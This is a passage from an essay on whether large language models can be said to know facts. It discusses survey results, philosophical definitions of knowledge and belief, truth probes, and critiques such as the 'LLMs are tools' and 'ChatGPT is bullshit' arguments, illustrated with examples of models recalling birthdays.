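| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes it, and the model or its inference is partly interpretable | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
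| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and only truthfulness motivates the model's belief in it | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions | the model probably knows, in the true-belief sense, both p and the relevant statements that follow | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Fierro and colleagues applied some of these conditions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model generated statements that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that mammals don't lay eggs, and that platypuses do. The last two statements imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by the strict true-belief definition the model doesn't know that they are. It passes the justified-belief test because its step-by-step explanation described the features of mammals correctly and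 treated the platypus as an exception. It also passes the prediction test because "mammals don't lay eggs" nearly always leads to correct predictions.

The verdict on true belief seems too harsh. Many people would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that most don't, and we wouldn't conclude that these people don't know what a platypus is. The second condition is even harder to meet, because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. That would include every theorem that follows from the axioms of arithmetic.

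Researchers usually apply a much weaker test. As Fierro and colleagues point out, many studies say that a model knows a fact if it correctly completes one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is". Under that test, whether the model counts as knowing Morrow's birthday would depend on the wording the researchers chose. It could even count as knowing Kalai's. WikiProfile requires four correct answers to differently phrased questions, which is much closer to the idea of a stable belief.

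Intellectual virtue, the most popular definition of knowledge among the philosophers, is also among the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking for internal differences between recalling a fact and guessing it. That would distinguish a model's recall of Einstein's birthday from its guess at Kalai's, but it wouldn't show that only truthfulness motivated the answer. People may not meet that condition either. A student who memorises Einstein's birthday only to win a quiz still knows it.

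### Whether anything in a model is a belief

Most of these theories presuppose belief. With people, we can measure belief by offering money. Suppose someone has to state a probability x that Einstein was born in March, and receives the following amount in dollars:

1 − (1 − x)² if he was, and 1 − x² if he wasn't

Someone who is 80 per cent sure does best by saying so, because she can then expect 84 cents, compared with 80 cents if she claims to be certain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this incentive doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the payment and may not care about money.

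Pre-training also rewards calibrated probabilities, but only for the next token. A model can predict that a biography will repeat a popular myth without representing the myth as true.

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for something that marks statements as true or false and influences what the model writes. They set four standards for such a representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

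- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should have learned. Einstein's birthday would be a fair test, and Kalai's wouldn't.
- **Coherence:** if it marks "Einstein was born on 14 March" as true, it marks the negation as false. It also gives the same verdict on a paraphrase and handles combinations such as "Einstein was born in March and Paris is in France".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works for birthdays, geography and arithmetic.
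- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

No single standard is enough. Any test of accuracy needs statements whose truth is settled, and among those statements, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, a coherent model should accept that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even, although nobody knows which. But, as with the truth probes, a representation of popular opinion could pass that test too.

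Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accurate beliefs rather than justified ones, even though a model trained on lies could have excellent reasons for false beliefs. They argue that it is hard to say what a model ought to conclude from most of the internet, and that true beliefs explain a model's successes better than reasonable ones do.

Truth probes have so far met these standards only in part, as their trouble with negation shows. But the standards may be stricter than necessary for a belief about a birthday. A model could link Einstein to 14 March and use that link whenever the date matters, without also marking the sentence "Einstein was born on 14 March" as true. Nobody has shown that people mark every fact they remember in this way. The experiments on invented biographies and edited facts are fairly good evidence of something like belief if a usable link is enough, but much weaker evidence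 if belief requires a general representation of truth.

Broersen instead thinks that believing a claim means committing to it in the face of uncertainty, and that we can't easily attribute either the commitment or the hesitation to a language model. That fits a base model drawing a date at random, but it fits GPT-5-mini less well, given its well-placed abstentions. His condition also seems too strict for people, most of whom believe they were born on a certain day without ever having hesitated about it.

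Broersen proposes to stop applying theories of human knowledge to models and, for practical purposes, treat a model's answers as its knowledge. This is convenient for assessing a chatbot, but it removes the distinction between giving Einstein's birthday and guessing Kalai's correctly by luck.

### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) avoid an all-or-nothing answer by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. A system has instrumental knowledge if it can respond successfully to a wide enough range of tasks. It has worldly knowledge if it answers by using a world model, by which they mean a simplified representation of things and their causes that preserves their structure.

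They grant language models instrumental knowledge, which they take to include more than grammar and word patterns. To predict the text after "TL;DR", an internet abbreviation that introduces a summary, a model has to work out that the task is to summarise. They use machine translation to show how far a system might get with instrumental knowledge and little or no worldly knowledge.

Yildirim and Paul tested the difference on GPT-4 in 2023. When asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, GPT-4 correctly chose the ball on the box in ten out of ten attempts. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it wrongly chose the cube on the sphere in eight out of ten. Someone who pictures the objects would give the same answer to both questions. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model might have compared how plausible the phrases sound, which works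 less well for rarer phrases.

They admit that they are partly speculating about how a system trained on text could acquire worldly knowledge. Like Søgaard, they start from the model's limited memory. One good way to compress descriptions of the world is to recover what produced them, but there are many others. They regard Othello-GPT as proof that this recovery can happen, but doubt that it happens as fully with ordinary language, which covers far more than a board of 64 squares. They cite a study by Abdou and colleagues, in which the correlation between how language models represent colours and how people perceive them was only about 0.2, even though colours have a simple structure and people write about them often.

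No physical structure determines a person's birthday, so birthdays need a different test from balls and boxes. We can test whether a model can use the date, for example by asking which of two people is older. The 2023 version of GPT-4 could recall birth dates but not compare them reliably. By Yildirim and Paul's distinction, it had instrumental knowledge of the dates and only a limited grasp of them as points in time. The same stored dates can support more worldly knowledge if the model writes them down before comparing them.

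### The map that doesn't know the way home

In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied to Yildirim and Paul in 2024 that language models have neither kind of knowledge. They argue that language models are tools, like maps and abacuses. A map doesn't know the way home, and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic. People use them to navigate and calculate, and the knowledge belongs to the people.

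They also object to the term "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists use for what an animal learns from the results of its own actions, as when a rat discovers that pressing a lever brings food. Predicting what comes next is different. Someone who sees green, yellow and red light appear on a wall in a repeating sequence can soon predict the next colour without realising that a traffic light outside is producing it or knowing what would make the sequence stop. Goddu and colleagues argue that people develop the idea of making something happen by acting on their needs, and that no amount of prediction from observation can provide it.

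The traffic-light argument does depend on a claim about correlation, much like Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. Both matter for questions about drugs and barometers, but they matter little for birthdays, which people also learn by reading.

Their main argument doesn't need the claim at all:

1. Only agents can know things.
2. Language models are tools and not agents.
3. Language models therefore know nothing.

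We can check this by replacing the language model with a program that calculates the positions of the planets from Newton's law of gravitation. Its programmers wrote the law into it, so it doesn't rely on correlations in data. It is still a tool, so by this argument it knows nothing about the planets. By the same argument, a language model that contained a perfect causal model of the world would know nothing about the world.

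The argument therefore doesn't support the view that models hallucinate because they have learned only correlations. Goddu and colleagues also reject the word "ignorant", since a map isn't the sort of thing that could be ignorant. But a map can be accurate or out of date, which matters to a driver. If a language model is like a map, we still need to explain why it is right about Einstein's birthday and wrong about Kalai's. Its lack of agency can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases.

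The second premise can be partly tested against evidence. A model that repairs software can run the program, detect that a test has failed and change the code, so it isn't limited to passively receiving a sequence. Goddu and colleagues could answer that it is still carrying out our task. That objection isn't enough on its own, since employees carry out other people's tasks too. The deeper objection seems to be that a model has no needs or interests of its own, and getting better at repairing software wouldn't give it any.

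Piccinini and Hetherington make action central to knowledge but still give representation a role. For them, knowing a fact is a kind of know-how. It means knowing how to represent the fact, ground the representation in the fact itself, store traces of it and use it to guide action. They developed this account for organisms with nervous systems. Applied to a model, it would make the model's answer for Einstein's birthday a much better candidate for knowledge than its answer for Kalai's, which isn't grounded in anything. The testimony reply bears on whether text provides enough grounding, and the work of Goddu and colleagues, discussed earlier, bears on whether writing an answer is an action.

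### Indifference to truth

In 2024 three philosophers argued that we should call a chatbot's statements bullshit rather than hallucinations. They use the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A typical case is a student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound well informed. Unlike a liar, the student isn't trying to make anyone believe something false, and some of what he says may be right.

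They argue that a chatbot is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and any it does have come from its design, which is to produce text that sounds human. They call this soft bullshit, and on their view a chatbot produces it even when it gives Einstein's birthday correctly. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, and they are less certain that chatbots produce it.

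*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply on a Springer Nature community site, objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to something that isn't an agent. The three philosophers had foreseen a version of this problem, which is that a rock doesn't care about truth either. They answer that a chatbot, unlike a rock, produces what look like statements. This defence is reasonable, but it makes "soft bullshit" a fairly weak criticism, because it would apply to any program that prints sentences without having intentions.

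A more serious difficulty is that a speaker can be indifferent to the truth and still know it. A quiz contestant who cares only about the prize money may know every answer. Herrmann and Levinstein make a related point about training, that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. The three philosophers accept that true sentences are often likely continuations, so a chatbot can be right more often than chance. Their charge of bullshit is therefore about the model's motives, not what information it has.

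They also argue that the word "hallucination" suggests connecting the model to real sources, a remedy they thought had already failed. That argument looks weaker now that web search prevents many such errors. The word "bullshit" describes the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai fairly well. But it would lead us to expect the same behaviour from every chatbot, and some have learned to decline most of the questions they would get wrong.

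### What more evidence could settle

If researchers had a complete account of how a model arrives at each of the four birthdays, they could say whether its answer about Garside came from the web page or from a guess, how many wordings of the question would retrieve Morrow's date, and whether any internal mark of truth affected the answers. That would settle most disagreements among people who think of knowledge as reliable or truth-tracking belief, and show how far the model meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

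The account wouldn't settle whether a knower must be able to defend its sources, care about the truth or have needs of its own. Hila, the three philosophers and Goddu and colleagues could accept every detail of it and still say that the model doesn't know when Einstein was born, because they disagree with reliabilists about what we should mean by "know".

The survey suggests that both kinds of disagreement are common. Of the philosophers, 54 per cent said that the language models of the time didn't know anything, and 11 per cent, or about six people, said that they did. When asked whether models could know things in theory, 33 per cent of the philosophers said no and 24 per cent said yes. Computer scientists were split on the models of the time (34 per cent yes, 31 per cent no), but 55 per cent thought that models could know things in theory and 21 per cent thought they couldn't.

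If everyone who said "no" in theory also said "no" about current models, about a fifth of the philosophers rejected the models of 2024 without ruling out later ones. Better models might change those people's minds, but presumably not the minds of the 33 per cent who said models couldn't know anything even in theory.

The respondents also disagreed about how to define knowledge. Among philosophers, 33 per cent wanted different definitions for humans and non-humans, while 30 per cent wanted the same one. Among computer scientists, 44 per cent wanted different definitions and 34 per cent the same one. Only 22 per cent of philosophers and 7 per cent of computer scientists denied that anything non-human can know things. But that question covered animals as well as machines, so a respondent could believe that a dog knows where its food is and still agree with Goddu and colleagues about language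 models.
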